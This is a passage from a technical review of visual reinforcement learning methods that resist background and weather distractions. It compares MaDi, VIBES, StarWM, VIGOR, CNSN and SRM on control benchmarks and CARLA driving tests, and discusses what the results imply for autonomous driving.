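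Overlay halves the contrast of everything in the frame. This does little harm when the subject is a large walker in the middle of the picture. But a distant cyclist at dusk may differ from the road by only a few brightness levels, and overlaying a busy photograph could hide the cyclist completely. The target still reflects the cyclist because it is computed from the clear image. The critic, which receives the image without a visible cyclist, can at best learn an average value over all the scenes that look the same. A driving version would have to limit the overlay to changes that leave every road user visible.

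### Masks and saliency

MaDi, the method of Grooten and colleagues, adds a small network M in front of the encoder. For every pixel, M outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the image by this mask before anything else happens. The critic's loss trains the mask too:

L = (Q(f(s ⊙ M(s)), a) − y)²

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the loss covers both clean and overlaid images. The mask network has three layers and makes the agent only 0.2% larger. It learns which pixels to dim without labels, from the critic's error. That error rises if the mask dims the walker's leg, and also if it leaves the sky bright, because the overlay changes the sky from one sample to the next while the target stays the same. The mask therefore depends on augmentation to learn to dim the background. Without overlay, MaDi averaged 183 on video hard, about the same as plain SAC. With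 overlay, it averaged 664, compared with SVEA's 481.

Grooten and colleagues define a distraction as a pixel that can take any value without changing the best policy or its expected reward. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly every pixel, even those showing a pedestrian, because the pedestrian remains visible when any one of them changes. Training avoids this problem because the loss depends on the whole mask at once, but the definition could not serve as a specification of what a driving system may ignore.

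They also tried the method on a real robot arm with a camera at its tip, which had to find a red dot on a monitor. The monitor's background was plain during training and showed videos during testing. Near the end of an episode, MaDi earned a reward of 1.95 per step with the plain background and 0.74 with video. SVEA fell from 1.18 to 0.47, and SAC from 1.38 to 0.32. MaDi was the best of the four methods tested, but it still lost more than 60% of its reward, and the arm moved visibly more slowly towards the dot. Although the robot was real, the distraction was still a video on a screen, unrelated to the task.

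Saliency methods start from what the critic already responds to. They compute how much Q changes when each input pixel changes, keep the pixels with the largest effect and black out the rest. SGQN, from 2022, used such maps to guide training and typically kept the top 2% to 5% of pixels, or about 140 to 350 in an image of 84 by 84. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to both clean and augmented images. With ŝ as the blacked-out image, the extra loss is

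L_sal = (Q(f(ŝ), a) − Q(f(s), a))²

SCPL penalises the critic when its estimate depends on pixels outside the map. It also uses SVEA's loss, trains a model to predict the next representation and the reward, and penalises differences between the actor's choices for clean and augmented images.

The map is computed from the critic's own sensitivities, so the procedure is partly circular. If the critic has not yet learned to respond to a pedestrian, the map blacks the pedestrian out, and L_sal penalises the critic for starting to respond. The ordinary value loss can correct this, but only through examples in which the pedestrian affected the reward. A fixed share of pixels also suits driving poorly, because a crowded junction contains more relevant detail than an empty motorway. Sun and colleagues suggest that the share should adapt.

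Their comparison covers five tasks, all with training on plain scenes:

| Method | Year | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2018 | 300 | 145 |
| SVEA | 2021 | 848 | 467 |
| SGQN | 2022 | 906 | 747 |
| MaDi | 2024 | 839 | 632 |
| SCPL | 2025 | 930 | 853 |

The improvement since 2018 is far larger than any plausible error, but the ranking of methods with similar scores is less certain. Here SGQN beats MaDi on video easy by 906 to 839. When Grooten and colleagues ran SGQN themselves, it averaged 741 on the same five tasks, well behind MaDi. On one of them, spinning an object with a robot finger, the two papers give SGQN 956 and 592. Each reports a spread of less than 30 points across seeds, so chance variation between runs can't explain the gap, but differences in code or settings probably do. A lead of 50 or 100 points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one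 method is better than another.

### World models and the cost of drawing the background

Most recent work on distractors uses DreamerV3, a widely used world model, as a baseline. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct each image from the model's representation, and its actor trains on imagined sequences instead of real ones. The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so if the robot fills a tenth of the frame, nine-tenths of the loss concerns the background. The representation has to encode the background for the decoder to reconstruct it.

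In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with a small shape placed over random video frames. The agent's actions changed the shape, its colour and its size, and the task had no reward. They trained simple classifiers to read these properties from the representation. DreamerV3's representation lost track of the shape over 15 imagined steps, though it precisely recorded the shape's random position, which was useless for prediction.

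VIBES, the method of Freed and colleagues, drops the decoder. It maximises

L = E Σ_t [log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)]

where z_t is the representation at time t, a_t the action and r_t the reward. The first term measures how well the world model p predicts the next representation from the current one. The second term does the same for a rival network q, called the adversary, which sees all the earlier images and actions. The third measures how well the representation predicts the reward.

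If the encoder leaves out how fast the walker's leg is swinging, the world model predicts the next leg position badly, while the adversary can infer the speed from the earlier images and predict the position well. This difference lowers L, so training pushes the encoder to include the speed. If the encoder leaves out the background video, the next representation doesn't contain the video either. Neither network then needs the video to predict that representation, so leaving it out does not lower L.

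Training alternates between improving the encoder, world model and reward predictor, with the adversary held fixed, and improving the adversary. The adversary's learning rate is three times the encoder's so that it can keep up with the encoder. The representation is a vector of 50 numbers, with its average length fixed at one and a little noise added, which together limit how much information it can hold.

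If the encoder mapped every image to the same point, the first two terms would cancel. Only the reward term prevents this, so any information VIBES keeps must help predict current or future rewards. Rare collisions are therefore a problem for VIBES too.

### How VIBES compares

Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with other methods on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, using 500,000 training steps and held-out test videos. They ran five seeds of each method they trained themselves. Their figures for CoRe, a contrastive world model from 2021, come from an earlier paper that used ten seeds. HRSSM, from 2024, combines masked images with a bisimulation loss. SAR is the sequential, action-based method that its developers also tested in a driving simulator. The last column below is the mean over the five tasks other than Reacher-easy.

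| Method | All six tasks | Reacher-easy | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 655 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 542 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 599 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 635 |
| VIBES with pixel reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 428 |
| DreamerV3-12M | 277 | 332 | 266 |
| SAR | 173 | 108 | 185 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 64 |

VIBES has the highest overall mean, and its lead is statistically significant, but much of that lead comes from one task, Reacher-easy. Without it, VIBES's mean is only 20 points above that of CoRe, a method five years older. On walker-walk, VIBES scored 574, below both CoRe (744) and a version of VIBES with pixel reconstruction (639). Freed and colleagues leave open the question of when reconstruction remains competitive.

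VIBES scored 424 points more than DreamerV3, but about a third of that gap comes from changes other than the loss, since the version of VIBES that redraws pixels also beat DreamerV3 by 140 points. The remaining 284 points, which separate the two versions of VIBES, are better evidence that redrawing the background hurts performance.

DBC and SAR, the two methods in the table that their developers also tested in a driving simulator, rank last. DBC's early results came from greyscale video without changes of colour or camera, which may partly explain its poor results here. Even so, a bisimulation loss alone clearly does not make an encoder robust to all three distractions.

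Li's method also removes the decoder. Instead of redrawing the image, the model is trained to use the current representation and the planned actions to pick out patches of the true future image from patches of other images in the training batch. Over three tasks with three seeds each, the method matched Dreamer on plain scenes and did much better than Dreamer when colour video played in the background. The tasks involve a walker, a running cheetah and a spinning finger, and depend mainly on things that the robot moves, so they don't test whether the method keeps information about a fixed target or another moving object.

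### Things that the robot's actions do not move

In Reacher-easy, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target that appears somewhere new in each episode. The task is mechanically simpler than walking, yet only VIBES and a version of it without the adversary solved it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods learn to represent whatever the agent's actions influence. The arm's actions don't affect the target, so these methods tend to leave it out of the representation, even though it determines the reward. VIBES keeps the target because the reward can't be predicted without it.

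The scores alone do not establish this hypothesis. DBC also learns from rewards and still failed, though it failed at everything else too. DreamerV3 does not prioritize things that the agent moves, so its low score probably has more to do with the capacity it uses to represent the background.

StarWM, the method of Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, provides a more direct test. It still redraws pixels, but an attention map over an 8-by-8 grid selects which regions enter the world model. A separate stream handles the rest of the picture, and the program discards that stream when the agent imagines the future. Two losses train the attention map:

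- **Inverse dynamics:** the attended features before and after an action must reveal which action it was.
- **Temporal contrast:** the attended features of consecutive frames must resemble each other more than they resemble features from other episodes.

In the Reacher task, inverse dynamics finds the arm but gives no signal for the target. Temporal contrast can find the target, because the target stays in place within an episode and differs between episodes, but a background video played in order also fits that pattern. StarWM scored 690 on Reacher when the background was shuffled video frames, and 391 when the same kind of video played in order. Also training the attention map to predict reward raised the score with ordered video to 789.

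The task with a ball attached to a cup by a string was harder. The agent controls the moving ball only indirectly, so the ball is the closest equivalent in these tests to another road user. StarWM scored 98 with shuffled frames and 114 with ordered video. Adding the reward signal raised both scores to about 300, which Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues count as a recovery, although it is still far below the maximum of 1,000. VIBES scored 844 on the ball task in its own, differently designed comparison, so low scores on this task are not inevitable.

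Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, rely on inverse dynamics as well. TaskSense masks the image before the encoder receives it and redraws only what the mask lets through. Its training loss adds two terms to DreamerV3's usual ones:

L_extra = 0.1 × (average brightness of the mask) + (error in the predicted action)²

The first term makes the mask dim as much of the image as possible, and the second stops it from dimming everything. With a random video frame behind the robot at every step, TaskSense averaged a return of 490 over six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On plain scenes, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 777. Most of that loss came from two running tasks, and on one of them the return fell from 724 to 474. Islam and Huber describe the two methods as matched on plain scenes, but filtering the image lowered the average return by 9%.

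TaskSense computes its mask from the previous representation, before processing the new image. That works for a cheetah's legs, which will be roughly where they were a moment ago. But a child running out from behind a van would first appear in a region that the mask may have dimmed. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat information that predicts the agent's actions as equivalent to information that matters for the task.

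In driving, the features that reveal the car's actions are not always the ones that matter to the task. Turning the steering wheel shifts the whole image, so a building's sideways motion reveals the action as well as the kerb's does, and an inverse dynamics loss does not train the representation to drop the building. Nor does that loss favour keeping the colour of a traffic light, which reveals nothing about how the car just steered. Temporal contrast has a similar weakness, because the buildings along a street look alike from one frame to the next and differ between drives. The training signal that keeps traffic lights and pedestrians in the representation has to come from the reward, labels or broad pretraining.

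### Training on plain scenes with a world model

World models have an additional problem when distractions appear only at test time. An unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar representation, the dynamics model makes its next prediction from it, and the error can grow with every imagined step. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with augmentation. It builds on TD-MPC2, a world model that plans ahead without reconstructing images.

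VIGOR splits each training batch in half. Images in one half receive only a small random shift, while those in the other half receive the shift and an overlaid photograph. From this mixture, the dynamics model has to predict the representations of later images that have received only the small shift:

L_DC = ‖d(z_mixed, a) − z_next‖²

Here d is the dynamics model. It predicts several steps ahead using its own earlier predictions, so the loss also penalises errors that build up. Another loss, adapted from the 2021 method SODA, makes the representations of the lightly and heavily altered copies of the same frame more similar.

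Park and colleagues trained every agent on plain scenes and tested it on seven kinds of visual change, using ten seeds. Over six control tasks, VIGOR averaged 778, SRM (an augmentation method from 2022) 752, and SVEA 726. The gap was wider on four robot-arm tasks, where VIGOR scored 132, SRM 92 and SVEA 83. In a follow-up on two of the arm tasks, removing the prediction loss cut VIGOR's score to 46% of its original value. On two control tasks, applying the strong augmentation to the whole batch, without the small shift, cut the score to 48% of its original value, because the dynamics model no longer had a stable target.

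HRSSM beat DreamerV3 by 322 points in the VIBES comparison but by only 28 here (663 to 635), and it trailed on the arm tasks (45 to 64). The two studies use different tasks and distractions, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the smaller lead is that HRSSM learns what to ignore from images in which it varies, and plain scenes lack that variation. VIGOR's training raised DreamerV3's score from 635 to 768, a larger gain than HRSSM's design achieved under these conditions.

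For driving developers, the range of conditions in the training data therefore matters at least as much as the choice of loss. A reward-based method such as VIBES needs recordings or simulations in which the weather and scenery change. Without them, developers have to add variety through augmentation, which covers only the changes they thought to imitate.

### Small task-specific and large general representations

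Another approach starts from an encoder that has already learned from photographs. PIE-G, from 2022, used a network trained to label the objects in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept its weights fixed. The encoder then has no loss of its own during reinforcement learning. The agent trains only the layers after it, with the usual critic error:

L = (Q(g(Φ(s)), a) − y)²

where Φ is the fixed encoder and g the trainable part. In the five-task comparison of Sun and colleagues, PIE-G scored 680 on video hard. That is far above SVEA's 467 but below SGQN's 747 and SCPL's 853. General visual features help a good deal, and they don't replace training that teaches the policy which features to use.

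Hiremath (2026), in *GIRL*, adds a fixed encoder to a world model. The encoder is DINOv2, a network that learned from a very large set of images without labels. A trainable layer compresses its output to 128 numbers, c, which help to predict the next representation. A small network g also has to recover them from the current one:

L_cm = ‖g(z) − c‖²

Hiremath argues that DINOv2's summary of an image changes little when the background changes but a lot when the robot's posture does. On a scale where 1 is expert performance, GIRL scored 0.81 and DreamerV3 scored 0.67 across eight control tasks. GIRL led by 0.10 on the plain tasks and by 0.22 on the three with replaced backgrounds. Without the DINOv2 features, GIRL's overall score fell to 0.72. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for VIBES because the replacement background was a single video frame in each episode and none of the rival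 methods was designed to resist distractors. The argument also depends on there being a single foreground figure, which a road scene lacks.

Freed and colleagues in effect tested whether an agent needs to discard the background at all. They used Realistic ManiSkill, where a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of real indoor scenes. Each episode uses one of 88 scenes as a still background. They encoded 5,000 frames per seed and found each frame's five nearest neighbours from other episodes. On the cube task, 8.0% of neighbours had the same background scene as the original frame when encoded by VIBES, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3-12M and about 1.1% expected by chance. VIBES therefore groups frames mostly by the positions of the gripper and cube, although it retains some information about the background.

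DreamerV3-12M nevertheless did as well as VIBES at the tasks. It scored 607 on the cube and 851 on the tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant with six seeds. DreamerV3-12M has 10.5 million parameters and VIBES has 3.3 million. A DreamerV3 with only 0.7 million parameters scored 435 and 105. With enough capacity, DreamerV3 could apparently store information about both the room and the task.

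The design favoured DreamerV3 because the test reused the 88 training scenes and DreamerV3 received about twice as many interactions with the simulator. The same 12M model scored only 277 on the Distracting Control Suite, where the background moves and the test clips are new. Extra capacity can make up for a representation cluttered with background detail when the background is familiar and still, but these experiments provide no evidence that it does so at this size when the background is new and moving.

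The argument for larger and more general representations is that the task may change. Freed and colleagues say that VIBES learns its representation for a single reward, and that information it discards for one task may be essential for another. It therefore has to learn the representation again for a new reward. They contrast this with DreamerV4, which first learns from unlabelled video without reference to any task, but needs a much larger model and dataset.

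This matters more for a car than for a walker, because the driving reward is unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose a developer trains an encoder with a reward for progress and staying in lane, then later adds a penalty for speeding. The encoder may have discarded the numbers on speed limit signs, and if so, training the later layers cannot recover them. Retraining the encoder changes the input to everything after it, so the developer can no longer rely on tests of the old version. A general encoder is more likely to have kept the numbers, in which case the developer could leave it unchanged.

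The main argument for a small representation is that it leaves the policy fewer irrelevant cues to learn. A general encoder also keeps building styles and clouds, and a policy trained in one city may come to rely on them. VIBES also saves computation, but removing seven million parameters would make little difference to driving models with billions.

For driving, the general encoder looks like the better starting point, provided that later training discourages the policy from using irrelevant features. It is harder to recover a relevant detail that the encoder has discarded, such as a speed sign, than to ignore an irrelevant one it has kept, such as a cloud. But the experiments don't settle the matter. Freed and colleagues never changed the reward after training, and they left DreamerV4 out of their comparison because it learns many tasks from recorded demonstrations. None of these studies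 compared a large pretrained model with VIBES on the same unfamiliar moving backgrounds.

### What the scores leave out

The benchmarks reward some kinds of invariance that would be dangerous in a car. Both main test beds change the robot's colour and count any resulting drop in return as a failure. Ignoring colour is correct there because a walker moves the same way whether it is yellow or blue. A driving encoder that ignored colour could not distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, or detect that the brake lights ahead had come on.

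The distractions in these tests never change what the robot should do. Rain in the background video doesn't make the floor slippery, and nothing in the video enters the robot's path. The tests therefore can't detect excessive invariance, where a policy ignores changes that should affect its actions. A better test would include a ball that sometimes rolls across the video and sometimes across the floor.

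Real scenery, unlike the random background videos, carries information about the task. Houses close to the road often mean a lower speed limit and a greater chance of children nearby, so a policy that relies on them can drive better in one town but make mistakes in another.

A high mean return can hide rare but complete failures. A policy that scores 1,000 in nineteen episodes and zero in the twentieth has a mean of 950, which would top most of these tables. Papers don't usually report how often an otherwise good policy fails this way. The simulator also has no equivalent of an injury, so a walker that falls loses only the reward for the rest of the episode and starts afresh in the next one.

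Camera movement is the part of these tests closest to driving, and it remains a weak point. Park and colleagues designed VIGOR for changes in appearance and found that camera rotations absent from its training were still difficult. A car's camera pitches forward under braking and leans with the road, so a driving policy has to handle such movement constantly.

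## Experiments in a driving simulator under changed weather

Most experiments that apply these methods to driving use the same motorway in the CARLA simulator. Zhang and colleagues set up the task for DBC, and later papers reuse much of their road, reward and camera arrangement. Few of those papers test in weather that was left out of training. In two studies that do, the methods that perform best in new weather differ from those that perform best with video backgrounds.

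### The motorway task and its reward

The agent drives on a figure-of-eight motorway in CARLA's Town04 map. It tries to go as far as it can in 50 seconds (1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds) without hitting the barriers or any of 20 other moving vehicles. Its five roof cameras produce the strip of 84 by 420 pixels described earlier, with 1.4 pixels per degree. At 50 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about three pixels, and a person half a metre wide spans less than one.

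At each step the agent receives the reward

r = v·û·Δt − 0.0001·impulse − |steer|

Here v·û is the car's speed along the motorway and Δt is 0.05 seconds, so the first term is progress in metres. The impulse of a collision is its force multiplied by its duration, in newton-seconds. The steering command runs from −1 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues penalised it because doing so helped training. The reward has no term for keeping in lane, obeying a speed limit or leaving a gap to the car ahead.

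The direct penalty is small even for a hard crash. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a wall at 24 km/h and stops receives an impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds, which reduces the reward by one unit. Holding the steering at full lock for one step carries the same penalty, and one metre of progress offsets either penalty.

A crash still reduces the agent's reward, because a wrecked car makes no more progress. In the driving experiments of *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, the episode also ends when the car crashes or leaves the road. An agent that would have driven another 400 metres then loses about 400 units of reward. The loss is the same whether the car hits a barrier or another car, and it is almost zero if the crash happens in the last second of the episode. Training on this reward teaches an agent to avoid collisions mainly because they stop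 it from moving.

### DBC's driving results

Zhang and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds and measured its driving over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a 2019 method that learns a representation to predict rewards and the representation's own next value. DBC's final return was 46.8% above that of the next best method. Agents trained to reconstruct the image did poorly, as they had with video backgrounds.

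DBC succeeded in 24% of episodes, DeepMDP in 17% and SAC in 12%. The results label success as "100m". If that means driving 100 metres along the motorway, DBC, the best agent in the comparison, fell short in 76% of its drives, and the other 24% must have averaged at least 429 metres to bring its overall mean up to 179 metres.

The paper also reports a "crash intensity" for each method, without a unit, of 4,604 for SAC, 2,673 for DBC and 1,958 for DeepMDP. These are most likely impulses in newton-seconds, the unit that the reward uses. If so, crashes reduced SAC's reward by 0.46 units per episode, equivalent to 46 centimetres of progress. DBC lost 0.07 units more than DeepMDP by crashing harder, but gained 72 units more by driving 72 metres further. Its crash intensity per metre driven was lower, at 15 newton-seconds against 18 for DeepMDP, so the harder crashes may reflect longer drives.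 The figures don't show how many collisions there were or what the car hit.

DBC's lead in distance is more than four times its standard error, so chance variation between episodes is unlikely to explain it. Its lead over DeepMDP in success rate is weaker evidence, because the gap is seven percentage points and, with 100 episodes per method, has a standard error of nearly six. Three training runs are also too few to estimate how much results vary from run to run.

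These experiments don't test the agent in new weather, since neither the main text nor the appendix describes any weather that Zhang and colleagues reserved for testing. They base their claim that the agent learns invariance to weather and time of day on its returns and on a map that places images with similar representations close together. One cluster contains cars that have flipped onto their left side next to walls of different colours in the evening sun. The encoder is right to group these images because the cars are all equally stuck. Images in another cluster show an obstacle on the right, which may be a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues call that difference irrelevant to the task, but this holds only while the truck keeps to its lane, since a truck, unlike a wall, can pull out.

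In DBC's experiment, an agent learned to drive to a limited extent while clouds, shadows and sunlight varied. This corresponds to the control experiments in which video played throughout training. Later work tested other methods on the harder problem of driving in weather the agent had not seen in training.

### Later methods on the same motorway

Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) used DBC's setup to test SPD, which combines weak and strong augmentation with predictions of actions and next representations, in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*. The sun, rain, clouds and shadows changed within and between episodes, but Kim and colleagues do not mention reserving any weather conditions for testing. SPD achieved the highest return over three seeds, with SODA, the 2021 augmentation method, close behind.

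Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between an encoder's representations of images taken at almost the same spot under different conditions. They collected 50 images at each of three places, a motorway, a town and a bridge. SODA's average distances were 1.74, 2.43 and 1.25 times SPD's. Kim and colleagues suggest that SPD drives best because its distances are smaller, but SODA's return was similar despite its much larger distances. The measure also depends on the overall scale of the representation, so an encoder could score well by making all its outputs smaller. Kim and colleagues treat rain as an irrelevant difference, so an encoder gets a better score if it gives wet and dry roads the same representation.

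The SAR and DSR experiments both report distances in metres, so they can be roughly compared. *Intrinsic Dynamics-Driven Generalizable Scene Representations for Vision-Oriented Decision-Making Applications* (Liang, Lai and Liu, 2024) introduces DSR, which trains the encoder to predict sequences of rewards, actions and future representations. The other methods in the table are DrQ, which is SAC with small random shifts of the image; CURL, which learns to match differently cropped copies of the same image; and PAD, which keeps training its encoder during the test.

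| Experiment | Method | Mean distance (m) | Successful episodes | Crash figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | DBC | 179 | 24% | 2,673 |
| DBC | DeepMDP | 107 | 17% | 1,958 |
| DBC | SAC | 123 | 12% | 4,604 |
| SAR | SAR | 219 | 30% | 4,023 |
| SAR | CURL | 173 | 14% | 4,311 |
| SAR | DrQ | 158 | 21% | 3,313 |
| DSR | DSR | 239 | not given | 10.6 |
| DSR | PAD | 182 | not given | 18.1 |
| DSR | CURL | 171 | not given | 19.8 |
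| DSR | DrQ | 161 | not given | 13.5 |

Only the distances can be compared across experiments, and only loosely. A drive in the SAR experiment counts as a success if it lasts the full 1,000 steps, so 70% of SAR's own drives ended early. The DSR experiment used three cameras instead of five, and its crash figures are evidently on a different scale. Both papers report each method's best scores, which inflates all the results. DBC is missing from the SAR comparison because its public code did not reproduce the expected performance. This is a reason for caution about DBC's own driving results, which rest on three seeds.

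SAR crashed harder than DrQ. Its developers suggest that agents which drive further have more chances to crash, which is consistent with SAR's lower crash figure per metre (about 18, compared with about 21 for DrQ). But an agent that drives further and then crashes harder is not clearly safer than one that stops sooner.

Liang and colleagues point out that agents in previous studies began every training episode at the same place, so an average drive of about 200 metres always covered the same stretch of road. An agent could do well there by memorising when to steer, using the trees and buildings as landmarks. DSR's agents started from about 100 places around the map. Average distances for DrQ and CURL barely changed, but the standard deviation of CURL's distance across training runs rose from 8 metres to 59, the same as PAD's. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for PAD's mean extends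 roughly 147 metres either side, so DSR's lead of 57 metres over PAD could be chance. The evidence that DSR outperforms DrQ, the algorithm it builds on, is much stronger.

SAR and DSR, like DBC, have no published test in weather that was new to the agent. Chen and Pan also report gains on a CARLA driving task for their method, which learns its own measure of similarity. These papers support the idea that an extra training signal for the encoder helps an agent learn to drive from busy images, but they offer little evidence about what happens when the images change after training.

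### Training in one weather and testing in six others

*Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains the clearest test of new weather on this task. The researchers trained each agent in one fixed weather condition for 200,000 steps, less than three hours of simulated driving. They then ran 50 episodes in each of six other weather conditions on the same map, and repeated the procedure with five seeds. They used DBC's reward and three cameras.

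The method they tested, CNSN, changes the encoder's internal values instead of the image. An encoder's early layers produce a stack of feature maps, each of which records where one kind of pattern appears. The mean and standard deviation of a map depend heavily on the brightness and contrast of the whole scene, while the arrangement of high and low values depends on what is where. During training, a step called CrossNorm gives each map A the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same map B from another image:

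A′ = σ_B·(A − μ_A)/σ_A + μ_B

Suppose a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the value at the edge of the road is 12. If the mean and standard deviation are replaced with those of the other image's map, say 4 and 1, the value becomes 5. The road edge is still one standard deviation above the mean, but the overall level has changed, so the agent has to rely on the arrangement of the values to drive. A second step, SelfNorm, rescales the mean and standard deviation by learned factors and stays active during testing.

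Images taken in the same weather have similar means and standard deviations, so CrossNorm takes these statistics from a random crop of the other image to widen their range. After training at a wet, cloudy sunset, the full method averaged 230 in the six new weather conditions. The average fell to 185 without cropping, 183 without SelfNorm, and 71 without CrossNorm.

The next table gives average returns for agents trained in heavy rain at noon. SVEA appears twice, once with overlaid photographs and once with random convolution, which changes the image's colours and textures by passing it through a layer of random weights.

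| Test weather | DrQ-v2 | DrQ-v2 with CNSN | SVEA, convolution | SVEA, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, noon (training) | 249 | 225 | 243 | 204 |
| Moderate rain, noon | −3 | 215 | 69 | 166 |
| Light rain, noon | −6 | 205 | 59 | 14 |
| Wet road, noon | 5 | 173 | 51 | −1 |
| Heavy rain, sunset | −3 | 221 | 79 | 87 |
| Moderate rain, sunset | −2 | 208 | 59 | 68 |
| Wet and cloudy, sunset | 118 | 211 | 184 | 30 |
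| Average of the six new weathers | 18 | 206 | 81 | 61 |

DrQ-v2, a 2021 successor to DrQ, has no special protection against changes in weather. Its return fell from 249 to −3 when heavy rain was changed to moderate rain at the same time of day, although a person would drive nearly the same way in both. Adding CNSN lowered the agent's return in the training weather by 10% but preserved most of the remainder when the weather changed. Averaged over both training weathers, the agent kept 97% of its training return after a change of weather with CNSN, compared with 14% without it.

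SVEA's scores varied widely between training runs. In moderate rain at noon, the convolution version averaged 69 with a standard deviation of 95 across the five seeds. Some of the trained agents must have driven nearly as well as in the training weather, while others hardly moved forward. All of them used the same code and had learned to drive well in the training weather, so a developer could not have predicted from training performance which ones would fail in the rain.

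The same paper tested CNSN with video backgrounds, where SVEA scored higher. On its four easier control tasks at the video-hard level, SVEA with overlay averaged 502 and DrQ with CNSN averaged 257. In CARLA, however, CNSN scored two and a half times as much as the better version of SVEA. This is probably because a change of simulated weather alters brightness, colour and contrast across the whole frame, which CrossNorm also varies, while a video background changes the arrangement of shapes, which CrossNorm does not. Robustness to video backgrounds and robustness to weather therefore seem to be separate properties, and a score for one is a poor predictor of the other.

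CNSN did well in these tests, but it may cause an agent to fail to slow down in fog. Fog lowers contrast across the frame, so much of the evidence of poor visibility lies in the statistics that CrossNorm trains the agent to ignore. The tests could not reveal this problem because their seven weather conditions are all wet and include no fog or night.

### Why the order of methods changes in RL-ViGen

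In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared methods across driving, indoor navigation, robot arms, robot hands and walking robots. They ran every method in one codebase, which makes the scores easier to compare. In CARLA, they used DBC's reward and trained the methods on a million frames in one fixed setting. They then tested with five seeds at three levels of difficulty, each with two weathers. The easy level has mild weather in bright or low light, the medium level has light and heavy rain at sunset, and the hard level has the low-light scenes that differ most from the training images.

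SRM, the augmentation method that came second in VIGOR's control-task comparison, did best. It works on spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across an image. A sky that gradually darkens has low frequencies, and the edges of lane markings have high ones. With F as the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies, SRM computes

F(ô) = M·F(o) + (1 − M)·F(Z)

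where o is the camera image, ô the altered one, Z an image of random noise, and M a mask of ones and zeros. Wherever M is zero, noise replaces that part of the image's frequencies. The agent has to choose suitable actions from what remains, and the missing part changes from sample to sample. Yuan and colleagues attribute SRM's lead to the large shifts in frequency that the weather causes. At night, for instance, much of the fine detail disappears.

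PIE-G did worse than its results elsewhere would suggest. Yuan and colleagues argue that the ImageNet photographs used to train its fixed encoder mostly contain high-frequency features, and that PIE-G does worse in dark scenes because they lack these features. They did not test this directly, for instance by blurring daylight images until their frequencies matched those of the night images. But the explanation fits PIE-G's results in indoor navigation, where it did best. That task also uses a first-person camera, so the viewpoint is unlikely to be the problem. The lesson for driving developers is that broad pretraining helps only with the conditions it covered. Current driving models are pretrained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so they may not share PIE-G's weakness at night.

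SGQN, the saliency method, had the second-highest video-hard score in the five-task control comparison described earlier. It did worse in CARLA, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the first-person view, where SGQN has no central figure to separate from the surroundings. It was also ineffective in indoor navigation, where the agent is again out of view, and did best when the camera moved around a robot hand that stayed in view. These results are good evidence that the difference between the walker's camera and the car's camera, described at the start, matters. However, SGQN also had trouble extracting salient information during motorway training, so part of its weakness may have been present before the weather changed.

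SRM, by contrast, did best in simulated weather but failed on robot-arm tasks with moving video in the background. CNSN shows the same pattern in a separate study with different code, which makes it more likely that robustness to weather and robustness to background video are distinct.

Scores in new weather can be misleading. DrQ held up better than expected, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that a training failure helped it. DrQ is prone to entropy collapse, which here meant that the agent produced much the same spread of actions whatever image it received. Changes in weather barely affect such an agent because it hardly uses its camera, yet it can still collect some reward on an open motorway.

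Yuan and colleagues also tested agents trained on the motorway on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts. Every method did badly. The main text says the test weather was heavy rain at sunset, but the appendix says it matched the training weather, so rain may have caused part of the drop. However, agents trained on a motorway have never had to steer round a roundabout, and background invariance would not teach them how.

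### Larger policies and reconstructed scenes

The agents on the Town04 motorway are small by present standards. Raw2Drive (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a camera-based policy on CARLA's much harder urban routes. It first trains a world model on the simulator's exact record of roads and traffic, which a real car would not have. That model then guides a second world model that receives only sensor data. Raw2Drive's main results come from benchmarks such as Bench2Drive, where weather, road and traffic all vary from route to route, so a single overall score can't isolate the effect of weather.

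RAD, also from 2025, replaces CARLA's artificial scenery with reconstructions of real streets. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to recorded images. RAD can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied, so the policy can drift out of its lane and receive the images a camera would capture there. The policy learns first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that penalises collisions and departures from the recorded path.

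Reconstruction narrows the gap in appearance between the simulator and the road, but it makes new weather harder to produce. The colours fitted to a street include the light and shadows from the day it was recorded. To test the same street at night or in rain, a developer has to record it again in those conditions or alter the reconstruction, and altering it brings back synthetic images. RAD's main comparison tests new places, using scenes kept out of training. The CNSN experiment compares familiar with unfamiliar weather on otherwise identical drives, but the main results of RAD and Raw2Drive do not include such a comparison.

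### How far robustness carries over to the simulator

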